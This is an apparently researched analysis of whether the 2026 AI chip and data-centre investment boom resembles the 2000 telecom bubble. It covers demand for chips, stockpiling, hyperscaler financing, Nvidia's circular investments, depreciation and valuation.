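OpenAI's next quarterly results could look healthy even if its revenue has stopped growing. Revenue of $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, which is 25% more than in the third quarter, because revenue rose so much between July and September. An investor in chip stocks who waited for the quarterly results would see the stall several months late.

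The stall matters less for chip makers if OpenAI's customers switched to a competitor such as Google, because they still need computing, though Google may supply it with its own chips. Insiders blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, and Forlini cites usage data showing a new Google model gaining market share. But GPT-6.2 came out only in November, so it probably can't explain the whole two-month stall. The insiders also said that existing customers hadn't increased their spending.

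Token data suggest that the slowdown in spending went beyond OpenAI. Customers' spending on tokens grew much more slowly in November than in October, because cheaper models and lower prices offset most of a sharp rise in use. OpenAI replied that its advertising and cybersecurity businesses were growing and that it was still at an early stage of realizing the technology's economic potential. That may be true, but it concerns the long run and doesn't address those two months.

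### Cheaper models that need fewer chips

At the end of September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. 孙 reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol did as well as Astra on difficult programming tasks at about a fifth of the cost. If the computing needed for each task fell by the same proportion, customers would have to run about five times as many tasks to keep the same chips busy. The saving in computing may be smaller, because a developer can also cut its price by accepting a lower margin.

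In April the newsletter kakashiii111 complained that AI developers were neglecting efficiency in their rush to release products. It cited reports that one new Anthropic model used 20% to 35% more tokens than its predecessor. It argued that developers short of computing power would eventually focus on efficiency, and that many of the chips on order would then be redundant.

During a shortage, using chips more efficiently doesn't reduce purchases much, because customers are waiting for any capacity it frees. Hood credited part of Azure's growth to engineers who got more work out of Microsoft's existing processors and storage, and Microsoft sold the extra capacity at once. After the shortage, Microsoft could use the same kind of improvement to meet growing demand without buying as many chips.

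### Why chip sales can fall while use grows

Suppose data centres contain 100 AI chips, all in use, and their owners replace a fifth of them each year. If use grows by 50% in a year, the owners need 50 more chips plus 20 replacements, so chip makers sell 70.

The next year starts with 150 chips. If use grows by 20%, owners need 30 more chips for growth and 30 as replacements. Chip makers sell 60, a fall of 14%, even though every chip is busy and total use has grown from 150 to 180. The table shows the second year's sales at other rates of growth:

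| Growth in use in second year | Chips for growth | Replacements | Total sales | Change from first year's 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 30 | 105 | +50% |
| About 27% | 40 | 30 | 70 | 0% |
| 20% | 30 | 30 | 60 | −14% |
| 10% | 15 | 30 | 45 | −36% |
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 30 | −57% |

In general, if the stock of chips grows by a fraction *g* in one year and owners replace a fraction *d* of it each year, sales fall in the following year if growth drops below

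$$\frac{g\,(1-d)}{1+g}$$

The faster the stock of AI chips has been growing, the more it has to grow the next year to keep chip sales level. Nvidia's sales doubled in the year to October 2026. If the world's stock of AI chips also doubled, and owners replace a fifth of it each year, they would need to expand it by another 40% the following year to keep sales from falling.

Investors were counting on far more than level sales. In September, analysts expected chip companies' profits to grow by 73.5% in 2027. If margins and prices stayed the same, the stock of chips would have to grow by about 84%, after already doubling, to produce those profits.

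Longer-range spending forecasts leave little room for several such years. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs projection that yearly capital spending on AI will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The forecast is optimistic by most standards, but it implies average growth of only 16% a year. If spending rose 73.5% in 2027, growth would have to average less than 5% a year from then until 2031 to match the projection.

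Owners have to replace old chips, which softens any fall in chip sales. Microsoft put about three quarters of its capital spending in the September quarter into short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*. If chips lasted three years instead of five, owners would replace a third of them each year, and sales in the example would fall by 4% instead of 14%.

But the example overstates how many chips need replacing early in a boom, when most of them are still new. If every chip lasts exactly five years and the number in use has grown by 50% every year, only about 8% need replacing in the following year, rather than the 20% in the example. A slowdown to 20% growth would then cut sales by about 28%. Owners can also keep old chips running when money is tight. If they put off half of the 30 replacements in the original example, sales would fall by 36%.

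More efficient models have the same effect as slower growth. Suppose people give AI 80% more work in the second year, but each task needs a third less computing. The stock of chips then has to grow by only 20%, and sales fall by 14%. Chip makers' revenue would fall further if each chip also cost less.

Companies that sell machines to chip factories are one step further from the final user. In the example, a chip maker built capacity for 70 chips a year and then sold 60. It would not need extra machines until sales passed 70 again, even though people would be using more computing than ever.

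### Double ordering and chips in storage

Shortages make demand look larger than it is. Suppose customers need 100 chips and the maker can supply only 80, so it shares them out in proportion to orders. A customer can get a larger share by ordering more than it needs, and once the others notice, they do the same. The maker may end up with orders for 200 chips and expand its factory. When customers have the 100 chips they needed, they cancel the rest, and orders collapse even though nobody is using less computing. Placing the same order with two suppliers, such as Nvidia and AMD, has a similar result.

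Nvidia counts revenue when it delivers its products, so double orders that customers later cancel can't have inflated the $115.8 billion. They would inflate forecasts, order books and plans for new factories, including the expectations behind Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments. The $115.8 billion could still include chips that customers have received and stockpiled.

A data centre takes about three years to build, by kakashiii111's estimate, and many companies in 2026 thought it safer to buy too much than to run short. The newsletter argued that Nvidia's next chips would need so much memory that other buyers rushed to book memory, storage, cooling equipment and ordinary processors.

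Chisholm and kakashiii111 can both be right. Owners may use every chip as soon as they install it, while other chips they have bought wait for a building or a power connection. Such a backlog wouldn't mean the buyers had been foolish, but they could use it up before ordering again. AI chips lose value as newer ones appear, which limits how much stockpiling makes sense. Memory chips stay useful for longer, and customers' stockpiles of them contributed to the downturns of 2019 and 2023.

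There is little evidence that stockpiles of uninstalled chips were large in 2026. The late-November reports of startups renting out servers they didn't need suggest that some companies had taken too much capacity. But those servers were already installed, and the reports don't show how many chips hyperscalers held in storage.

### Measuring lasting use

The share of installed chips that are busy can't settle the argument, because a company with a full warehouse can still run every installed chip all day. Other measurements would distinguish the two cases better:

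| Measurement | If use is keeping up | If buyers are stockpiling |
|---|---|---|
| New data-centre power compared with chips delivered | Both grow together | Deliveries run ahead |
| Equipment that buyers own but haven't put into service | A steady share of purchases | A growing share |
| Paid spending on AI compared with installed computing | Both grow together | Spending lags |
| Orders when delivery times get shorter | Few cancellations | Many cancellations |

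AI chips can't run without power, and power capacity is hard to fake, so comparing it with chip sales gives a rough check for stockpiling. Huang puts the cost of AI infrastructure at $50 billion per gigawatt. If Nvidia's products account for 60% of that, the data-centre products it sold in the October quarter would need about 3.6 gigawatts. If only 2 gigawatts of suitable capacity opened each quarter, more than 40% of the chips would be idle. A delay of a few months between delivery and use is normal, so the gap would suggest stockpiling only if it persisted or widened.

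Company accounts could provide the second measurement. Firms generally start to depreciate a machine, spreading its cost over its useful life, only when it is ready for use. If a hyperscaler's spending on chips rises sharply for several quarters and its depreciation doesn't rise too, the company may be holding equipment it can't yet run. But the figures usually combine chips with unfinished buildings, so outsiders would need a more detailed breakdown than most companies publish.

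Customer spending is the best test of whether AI use will last. Token counts can rise sharply because a price fell or because a new model uses more tokens for the same task, and free users can keep chips busy for as long as investors will fund them. Wang and Chen say that whether AI investment pays off depends on customers' willingness to pay, how long the equipment lasts and how fully its owners use it.

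Nvidia's delayed quarterly report should give some early clues, because such reports list a company's inventory, what customers owe it and how much of its revenue comes from its largest buyers. Inventory or unpaid customer bills growing much faster than sales would suggest that customers were having trouble taking or paying for chips. Normal levels would be reassuring about Nvidia but wouldn't rule out stockpiles that customers had already paid for.

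## Who pays for the chips, and does the financing resemble that of 2000?

Until 2026 the largest buyers of AI chips paid for them mainly out of their own profits, which most of the new telecom carriers of the 1990s could not do. During 2026 the chip buyers' spending rose to nearly as much as the cash their businesses produced. Most of the money still comes from very profitable companies, but a growing part comes from lenders, and some comes from Nvidia itself.

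### Spending has almost caught up with cash

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier and nearly as much as in all of 2024. The table compares their capital spending with their operating cash flow, the cash a company's ordinary business brings in before it pays for new buildings and equipment.

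| Period | Capital spending ($bn) | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Spending as share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250 | 460 | 54% |
| 2025 | 410 | 580 | 71% |
| Year to September 2026 | About 640 | About 700 | About 90% |
| 2026, company guidance | 720–740 | – | – |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are rounded sums from the companies' accounts. The cash flow for the year to September 2026 is an estimate, made by adding capital spending to the $62 billion of free cash flow (what is left after capital spending) that Fitzgerald reports. The four companies' free cash flow was $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion, part of which came from a European fine and a bill for TPU inventory.

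None of the four companies had given a spending figure for 2027 by the end of October. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Even if operating cash flow grew by another quarter, to about $875 billion, that spending would exceed it by about $125 billion, before any dividends or share buybacks.

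Spending of a trillion dollars in 2027 would be only about 37% more than in 2026, while in September analysts expected chip companies' profits to grow by 73.5% in 2027. Both forecasts can come true only if other buyers increase their spending faster than these four, chips make up a larger share of the spending, or chip margins rise.

### Bonds, leases and promises to pay

Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. The figure comes from the Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, describes as the first of its reports with a section on data-centre debt. Such borrowing made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from under 6% in 2023. (Investment-grade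 bonds are those that rating agencies consider fairly safe.)

The Bank of England's estimate is much smaller than the Fed's. It expected hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or about 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the Bank's figure leaves out chip makers and data-centre operators and the Fed compares AI debt with a narrower group of bonds.

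Seven companies (the four hyperscalers plus Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle) had around $800 billion of ordinary debt on their balance sheets and more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't count as debt. Over $1 trillion of these commitments were for leases the companies had signed but which had not yet begun. A lease goes on a tenant's balance sheet only when the tenant can use the building. The other $2 trillion or more consisted of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay whether or not it takes the goods.

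The Fed warns against adding the $3 trillion to the debt, because the payments stretch over many years and are not discounted to present value. Some of the commitments are also for ordinary purchases. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, including energy and inventory. Still, the total was growing fast. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites the rating agency Moody's, which counted $662 billion in off-balance-sheet commitments at five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, already more than their debt.

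Meta's data centres in Louisiana and Texas show how a company can build without borrowing in its own name. They should cost $41 billion. Meta puts in 20%, or $8.2 billion, and outside investors provide the other $32.8 billion through separate companies that own the buildings. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 for the Texas site and in 2029 for the Louisiana one.

When Meta announced the Louisiana deal in October 2025, it took an initial lease of only four years, with options to extend. It also promised the owners a capped payment if it left and the buildings had lost too much value. That promise lets the owners borrow cheaply, because lenders are relying on Meta's credit. Meta can still leave, but it would owe the payment when demand for the buildings was weak.

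### Following $30 billion around a circle

Circular financing is a broader kind of vendor financing, in which the supplier may also buy shares in its customer and the money may return through another company. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI is the best-known case. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion. Jensen Huang later called that figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). The planned investment became a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

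The money can travel like this:

1. Nvidia pays $30 billion for OpenAI shares, which it records as an asset.
2. OpenAI spends the cash, largely on renting computing from cloud companies.
3. The cloud companies spend part of that rent on Nvidia's chips, or on repaying loans that they took out to buy them.
4. Nvidia records the chip sales as revenue.

If half of the $30 billion comes back as chip orders, Nvidia reports $15 billion of sales. At a 75% gross margin, those chips cost $3.75 billion to make. If OpenAI prospers, Nvidia has made a profit on the chips and owns valuable shares. If the shares become worthless, Nvidia has spent $33.75 billion and received $15 billion, a loss of $18.75 billion. Until then, its reported sales would look equally healthy in either case.

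OpenAI has variations of this arrangement with its other suppliers, and companies have revised several of the deals since announcing them. The table gives the latest terms found for the main deals and dates them, since some may have changed again. The Oracle figure comes from press reports, and the AMD and CoreWeave terms come from company announcements.

| Arrangement | Terms | As of |
|---|---|---|
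| Nvidia owns part of OpenAI | $30bn stake, down from a possible $100bn | Early 2026 |
| Nvidia guarantees OpenAI's data-centre lease | Under $120bn, down from $250bn | August 2026 |
| AMD gives OpenAI rights to AMD shares | Up to 160 million shares, in stages, as OpenAI buys six gigawatts' worth of chips and AMD's share price reaches set levels | October 2025 |
| OpenAI rents computing from Oracle | About $300bn over roughly five years | September 2025 |
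| OpenAI rents computing from CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn | September 2025 |
| Nvidia supports CoreWeave | $2bn share purchase, plus a promise to buy unsold capacity until 2032, initially worth $6.3bn | January 2026 |

*Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports the smaller guarantee for OpenAI. Such large revisions are a reason to distrust totals of announced deals. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, a few months after its chief executive had spoken of $1.4 trillion in commitments.

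Oracle is in a weaker position than the hyperscalers because it has to build for OpenAI before OpenAI pays. That February it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half by selling shares and similar securities. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, Oracle would still have the debt and would have to rent the data centres to someone else.

### How exposed is Nvidia?

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It had also guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations and committed $32 billion to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. If Nvidia meets its forecast for the quarter to January, its sales for the year will be about $424 billion.

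| Type of exposure | Amount ($bn) | Share of yearly sales |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchases, nine months | 58 | 14% |
| Guarantees | 118 | 28% |
| Commitments to neoclouds | 32 | 8% |

One project in Ohio, PORTS-Pike, accounts for $105 billion of the guarantees. That $105 billion is probably the reduced OpenAI guarantee, because the amount and purpose are similar.

Lucent's promises of customer loans around 2000 came to about a quarter of its yearly sales. Nvidia's guarantees alone are now a slightly larger share of its sales. But Nvidia can afford bigger losses than Lucent could. At current sales, its gross profit is over $300 billion a year, enough to cover the loss of everything in the table. The losses would probably come when sales were falling too, however, and James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that this leaves Nvidia "double exposed".

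Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies over those nine months, while its sales were about $294 billion. If all of that money had come back as chip orders, it could account for about a fifth of sales and 40% of the roughly $146 billion by which sales rose. The true proportions must be lower, because the companies Nvidia invests in also spend money on salaries, electricity and other suppliers.

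In late 2025 Nvidia answered critics by telling analysts that its investments were small compared with its revenue. That was right at the time, when they were about 3% of sales over the first nine months of that financial year, but a year later they were 20%.

The calculation leaves out guarantees, which can support a lot of buying without any cash from Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that chip makers also guarantee the resale value of chips that customers have pledged for loans. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion to buy chips, and the chip maker promises the lender that they will be worth at least $400 million in three years. If a glut cuts their value to $150 million, the chip maker could owe $250 million while the same glut hurts its sales of new chips.

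### How chip life changes reported profit

A company depreciates a machine by subtracting part of its cost from profit each year over the machine's useful life. The company estimates that life itself, and a longer estimate makes early profits look higher.

Suppose a cloud company spends $100 billion on chips that will bring in $40 billion a year, after running costs, for six years:

| $bn a year | Three-year estimate | Six-year estimate |
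|---|---|---|
| Income before depreciation | 40 | 40 |
| Depreciation, years 1–3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Profit, years 1–3 | 6.7 | 23.3 |
| Depreciation, years 4–6 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Profit, years 4–6 | 40 | 23.3 |

Profit before tax over the six years is $140 billion either way, and the company pays the same cash for the chips. But reported profit in the first three years is three and a half times as high under the six-year estimate. If the chips turn out to be worthless after three years, the company has to write off the remaining $50 billion at once.

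The effect is larger when spending grows every year, because newer purchases outweigh older ones. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. If the same share applied to the roughly $730 billion that the four hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026, a three-year life instead of six would add about $79 billion a year to their depreciation on that year's purchases alone.

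### Michael Burry's criticism

Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers in November 2025 of understating depreciation. He argued that AI chips become obsolete in two or three years, and estimated that depreciating them over longer periods would overstate the industry's profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By his estimate, Oracle's profits would be about 27% too high by 2028, and Meta's about 21%. Burry had bets against Nvidia at the time, so he stood to gain if investors agreed with him.

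Nvidia replied that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that its A100 chips from 2020 were still running at high utilization. CoreWeave, which uses six years, said that its A100s were fully booked and that it had rented out a batch of H100s again at close to the original price. Burry objected that a chip can be busy without being profitable, which is true but doesn't show that old chips are unprofitable.

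The hyperscalers disagreed about how long servers last. Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years in January 2025, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing faster progress in AI.

Evidence on how long chips stay in paid use mostly favours the companies. Microsoft's Azure rented out machines with Nvidia's V100 chip from 2018 until September 2025, and A100s were in demand in the spring of 2026, nearly six years after their launch. But V100s aged at a time when AI chips were improving more slowly and far fewer companies were buying AI chips. In early 2026, a shortage also gave customers little choice.

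Rents are a better test of a depreciation schedule than whether the chips are still in use. Spreading a chip's cost evenly over six years makes sense if it earns about the same amount every year. On SemiAnalysis's figures, H100 rents on one-year contracts fell by about 43% between late 2023 and October 2025, so a six-year schedule then looked too slow. By April 2026 rents had recovered to about 19% below their late-2023 level, and six years looked much more reasonable. The right schedule therefore depends on whether the chip shortage lasts, which accountants can't know.

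A shortage of electricity can shorten a chip's useful life. If a data centre has no spare power and a new chip does several times as much work per watt, the owner may make more money by replacing an old chip that still works.

### What revenue does the spending need?

The yearly revenue *R* needed to pay back an outlay *I* is

$$R = \frac{I}{m \times A}, \qquad A = \frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}$$

Here *m* is the share of revenue left after running costs but before depreciation, *n* is the life of the equipment in years and *r* is the yearly return that investors want. If they want only their money back, *A* is simply *n*. With a margin of 60%, roughly what CoreWeave reported in 2025, $100 billion of chips needs this much revenue a year:

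| Chip life | To recover the outlay | To earn 10% a year as well |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $56bn | $67bn |
| Six years | $28bn | $38bn |

Suppose the hyperscalers spend 65% of their $730 billion in 2026 on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last twenty. At the same margin and return, they would need about $230 billion of extra revenue a year, or about $370 billion if the equipment lasts only three years. Spending $1 trillion in 2027 would add at least another $320 billion a year to the revenue they need.

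OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. The spending can produce other revenue too, since hyperscalers also use the equipment for advertising, ordinary cloud services and their own AI products. Amazon's spending figure also includes warehouses. Still, the $108 billion gives a sense of how much more customers would have to pay.

Contract prices are a more direct check. A gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, so by the same arithmetic it needs about $16 billion of revenue a year if the equipment lasts six years and $25 billion if it lasts three. The five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors examined bring in $9.7 billion to $18.7 billion per gigawatt a year, so the best of them are enough in the six-year case but not in the three-year case. If customers pay for electricity separately, the margin might be nearer 80%,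 and $12 billion a year would be enough in the six-year case. Short-term rents of around $40 billion a year exceed all of these amounts, but owners can't count on them for six years.

### What central banks have warned about

The Fed's November report compared data-centre construction with the telecom boom and found that investment might soon outpace it, according to a Chinese summary by Yicai. It also noted the important difference that hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026. In a survey for the report, 20 of 23 market contacts (87%) named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring. The survey shows what worries these contacts and does not estimate how likely a crisis is.

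Michael Barr, a Fed governor, was most concerned about complexity. He warned that when investors get scared, complicated financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". The Bank of England reached a similar view later that month. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that the Bank thought share prices still looked high on some measures, even after the autumn falls, and that circular financing made trouble in one place more likely to spread. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, had warned that a delay in profits would be enough to cause problems, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

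In January, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, counted more than $200 billion of private loans to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing. The International Monetary Fund estimated the same month that a moderate fall in AI share prices, along with tighter lending, could reduce world growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

Others were calmer. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in an August interview that companies with high earnings were doing the borrowing and that he was not as worried about the leverage, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, a fund manager that lends to data-centre projects, put the data-centre boom at less than half the size of the American housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP. Williams's point holds for Microsoft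 or Alphabet but is weaker for the neoclouds and developers, and the hyperscalers' cash flow worsened after the interview.

### How far would losses spread?

If AI revenue disappoints, shareholders would lose first and most. The hyperscalers would still have to pay their bondholders and landlords, and they have large businesses to pay from. Their guarantees would shift losses from lenders to their own shareholders. A pension fund that lent money for Meta's data centre is therefore much safer than one that lent to a neocloud whose main customer is OpenAI.

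Lenders to weaker companies would come next. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private-debt vehicles hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt. Some of these lenders were already under strain. Business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller firms, were limiting how much investors could withdraw. These limits prevent a rush to sell loans at any price, but they also leave the funds with little new money to lend when borrowers need to refinance.

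The largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities, but much of it was to companies very unlikely to default. If the banks lost 5% of the total, they would lose $50 billion, somewhat less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2025. The Fed still considered the banking system sound. A repeat of 2008 would require much larger losses, or banks with far more exposure to private lenders than they have reported.

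The wider economy could suffer even if every bank survived. Chip shares in the S&P 500 were worth very roughly $8 trillion in early December 2026. By a common rule of thumb, shareholders spend three cents less a year for each dollar they lose, so a further 40% fall would reduce annual spending by about $100 billion, or 0.3% of American GDP. A cut in construction would probably do more damage. If the four hyperscalers reduced their capital spending by a third, annual spending would fall by about $240 billion, or roughly 0.75% of GDP. Part of that loss would fall on chip and memory makers in Taiwan and South Korea, and part on American builders, electricians and power companies.

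## Where does the comparison with 2000 hold, and where does it fail?

The AI chip boom and the networking boom of the late 1990s are most alike in how far share prices fell and in how much suppliers depended on their customers' building plans. They differ most in valuation. Cisco's market value was at least 150 times its yearly profit at its peak in March 2000, while Nvidia's was about 34 times at its record in October 2026.

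| Feature | Around 2000 | 2026 | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Cisco at 150 to 200 times profit | Nvidia at 34 times profit | A lot. Cisco's shares fell 89% although its yearly sales ended where they started. |
| Profits | Cisco kept about 14% of sales as profit | Analysts expected chip makers to keep 51% | A lot, in both directions. The profits are real, but competition has more to take away. |
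| Spare capacity | Fibre capacity had outgrown demand at least 25-fold | Cloud companies short of computing, with signs of a surplus in late November | The most. Carriers stopped ordering because they already had enough. |
| Buyers' finances | New carriers with heavy debts | Hyperscalers spending about 90% of their cash flow, plus weaker neoclouds and AI developers | More for how bad a slump gets than for whether one starts. |
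| Life of the asset | Decades for a trench or conduit | Roughly three to six years for a chip | Somewhat. A surplus of chips clears sooner but leaves less behind. |
| Concentration of customers | Many carriers and ordinary businesses | Three direct customers provide 36% of Nvidia's revenue | Somewhat. A few decisions can move sales quickly. |

A surplus of chips should be easier to work off than the fibre surplus was. Suppose data centres hold twice as many chips as they need, use grows by 30% a year, and owners retire a fifth of the chips each year without replacing them. Use would then match capacity in about 17 months. If they retired none, it would take about 32 months. The fibre surplus was also far larger. Even with traffic doubling every year, a 25-fold excess takes more than four and a half years to fill. Better optics also kept multiplying the capacity of fibre already in the ground,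 whereas an installed AI chip can do more only if its software improves.

Customer concentration makes the chip makers' position worse than Cisco's in one respect. South (2026), in *Is Nvidia the Next Cisco?*, reports that three direct customers made up 14%, 11% and 11% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October. Take a chip maker with $100 of revenue, a 75% gross margin and $10 of overheads. If three customers of that size halved their orders, its revenue would fall by 18% and its profit by 21%. (Some direct customers may be manufacturers that build servers for others, so the final buyers could be more or less concentrated than this.)

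### What investors paid for Cisco and Nvidia

At its March 2000 peak of $80.06 a share, Cisco was worth $555.5 billion. *In March 2000, Cisco Briefly Became The World's Most Valuable Company* (Tiarsmith, 2026) puts Cisco's price-to-earnings ratio (P/E) above 200. Dividing the market value by Cisco's reported profit for fiscal 2000, $2.7 billion, gives 206. A lower P/E of 150 is based on Cisco's preferred measure of profit.

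Nvidia's P/E fell from 34 at the shares' record high on 6 October 2026 to 15 on 20 November, when they closed at $125.53, according to Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*. That was its lowest P/E since at least 2014, and the median over those years was 45. Phillips also uses adjusted profit, so 150 is the fairer number to compare with these. By the end of November the shares had recovered to about $153, or 18 times profit.

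Nvidia's profit per share over the previous four quarters rose by about 19% between the two dates, from roughly $7.04 to $8.39, because a record quarter replaced a weaker one. The share price therefore fell only because the P/E fell. At their low in October 2002, Cisco's shares still cost about 30 times the company's reported profit per share for the previous year, twice Nvidia's P/E on 20 November. But Cisco's profit was depressed by then, while Nvidia's was the highest it had ever been.

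(Published P/Es for Nvidia vary a lot. Tiarsmith gives 37 for early November, after the shares had already dropped, presumably on older profits. South gives 13 for later that month and compares it with 25 for Cisco, but that seems to be Cisco's P/E in 2026 rather than in 2000.)

A P/E also depends on honest accounts. Phillips cites a Reuters report that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, were examining Nvidia's accounting. An inquiry gives investors a reason to pay less for the same reported profit, even though it doesn't show that anything is wrong.

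### Technology's share of value and of profits

The difference in valuation extends to the whole technology sector. In June 2026, technology reached 39.4% of the S&P 500's value, having earned more than a quarter of the index's profits over the previous year. That was almost twice its share of profits in early 2000, when it made up nearly 35% of the index's value, according to Bespoke figures that Reuters published.

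If "more than a quarter" means 26% and the share in 2000 was 13.5%, technology's P/E relative to the index was

$$\text{2026: } \frac{39.4}{26} \approx 1.5 \qquad\qquad \text{2000: } \frac{35}{13.5} \approx 2.6$$

Investors paid about 50% more for a dollar of technology profit than for an average dollar of profit in June 2026, and about 160% more in March 2000. (LPL's estimate for 2000 is lower, at twice the index's P/E. It may rest on forecast profits, which leave out many write-offs and losses.)

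The index includes technology itself, so these ratios understate the gap between technology and everything else. Technology's P/E was about 1.8 times that of the rest of the index in 2026 and 3.5 times in 2000. Closing that gap through a fall in technology shares alone would have required a drop of 46% in 2026 and 71% in 2000. After the 2000 peak, technology's weight in the index fell to 12.8%, close to its old share of profits, although its profits were falling too.

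By September 2026 most of the remaining premium was outside chips. Yardeni's figures imply that investors paid about 27 times forecast profit for the sector's other companies, such as software and computer makers, and 16.5 times for chip companies. If the forecasts were right, chip stocks were cheaper than the rest of the sector.

Jeff Buchbinder of LPL makes a similar case from profit forecasts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, reports that technology stocks traded at about 25 times forecast profit in May 2026, compared with 58 times at the 2000 peak. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, had risen about 140% since the release of ChatGPT, compared with 1,090% between the stock-market debut of Netscape, an early web browser company, and March 2000. Chip shares rose much more than 140%, so the gap between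 the two booms is smaller for them.

### How much growth did the price require?

A high P/E can be worth paying if profits grow fast enough. Suppose an investor wants a yearly return of *r* and expects to sell after *n* years at a different P/E. Leaving out dividends, profit per share has to grow each year by *g*, where

$$1+g = (1+r)\left(\frac{\text{P/E when buying}}{\text{P/E when selling}}\right)^{1/n}$$

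The table follows Phillips in assuming a 10% return and a final P/E of 20 after five years.

| Purchase | P/E | Yearly profit growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 | 150 | 65% |
| Nvidia, 6 October 2026 | 34 | 22% |
| Nvidia, 20 November 2026 | 15 | 4% |
| Nvidia, end of November 2026 | 18 | 8% |

Cisco needed to raise its profit from about 53 cents a share to $6.45 in five years. Its profit grew by about 11% a year, which would have been a good result for most companies, but it reached only about 90 cents a share in fiscal 2005.

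Even by 2026, Cisco's profit hadn't grown enough to justify its share price in March 2000. For the stock to return 10% a year from then until the autumn of 2026, profit would have had to grow by about 19% a year and reach $50 a share. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cisco Q1 2027* (2026) reports adjusted profit of $1.40 a share for the latest quarter, or $5.60 at a yearly rate, which means profit had grown by only about 9% a year. Dividends lower the required growth a little, but the 9% slightly overstates Cisco's growth because the latest quarter was exceptionally strong. The AI boom had raised its networking revenue by 43% in a year.

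Nvidia's price asks for much less. At the end of November a buyer needed profit of about $12.30 a share by 2031, compared with $8.39 over the past four quarters. Analysts expected more than that within a year. Nvidia's forward P/E of 8.2 on 20 November implies a forecast of about $15.30 a share. If that forecast came true, profit could then fall by a fifth and the buyer would still earn 10% a year. (Phillips calculates that Nvidia's profit has to grow by only 7.9% in total from the 20 November price. The formula gives about 20% in total. Share buybacks or dividends may explain the difference.)

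In *NVIDIA Is Shockingly Cheap Right Now*, Jadeja (2026) tried several scenarios and found only one in which NVIDIA's shares could double in three years. For the shares to double from their end-of-November price with a final P/E of 20, profits would have to grow about 22% a year.

Nvidia could meet the conditions in all these calculations more easily than Cisco could. But if Nvidia earned half as much in 2031 as it did over the past year, a P/E of 20 would value the shares at $84, a 45% loss for the buyer.

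### Low P/Es at the top of a cycle

A low P/E can be misleading when profits are at a cyclical peak. In May 2018, buyers of Micron paid less than six times that year's profit. But Micron's profit averaged $3.9 billion a year from 2019 to 2025, little more than a quarter of the 2018 figure, so those buyers had paid around 20 times its average annual profit over that period.

Cisco's high P/E in 2000 and Micron's low one in 2018 both came before a crash. The important comparison is between a company's price and the profit it can keep earning, which its latest results don't show.

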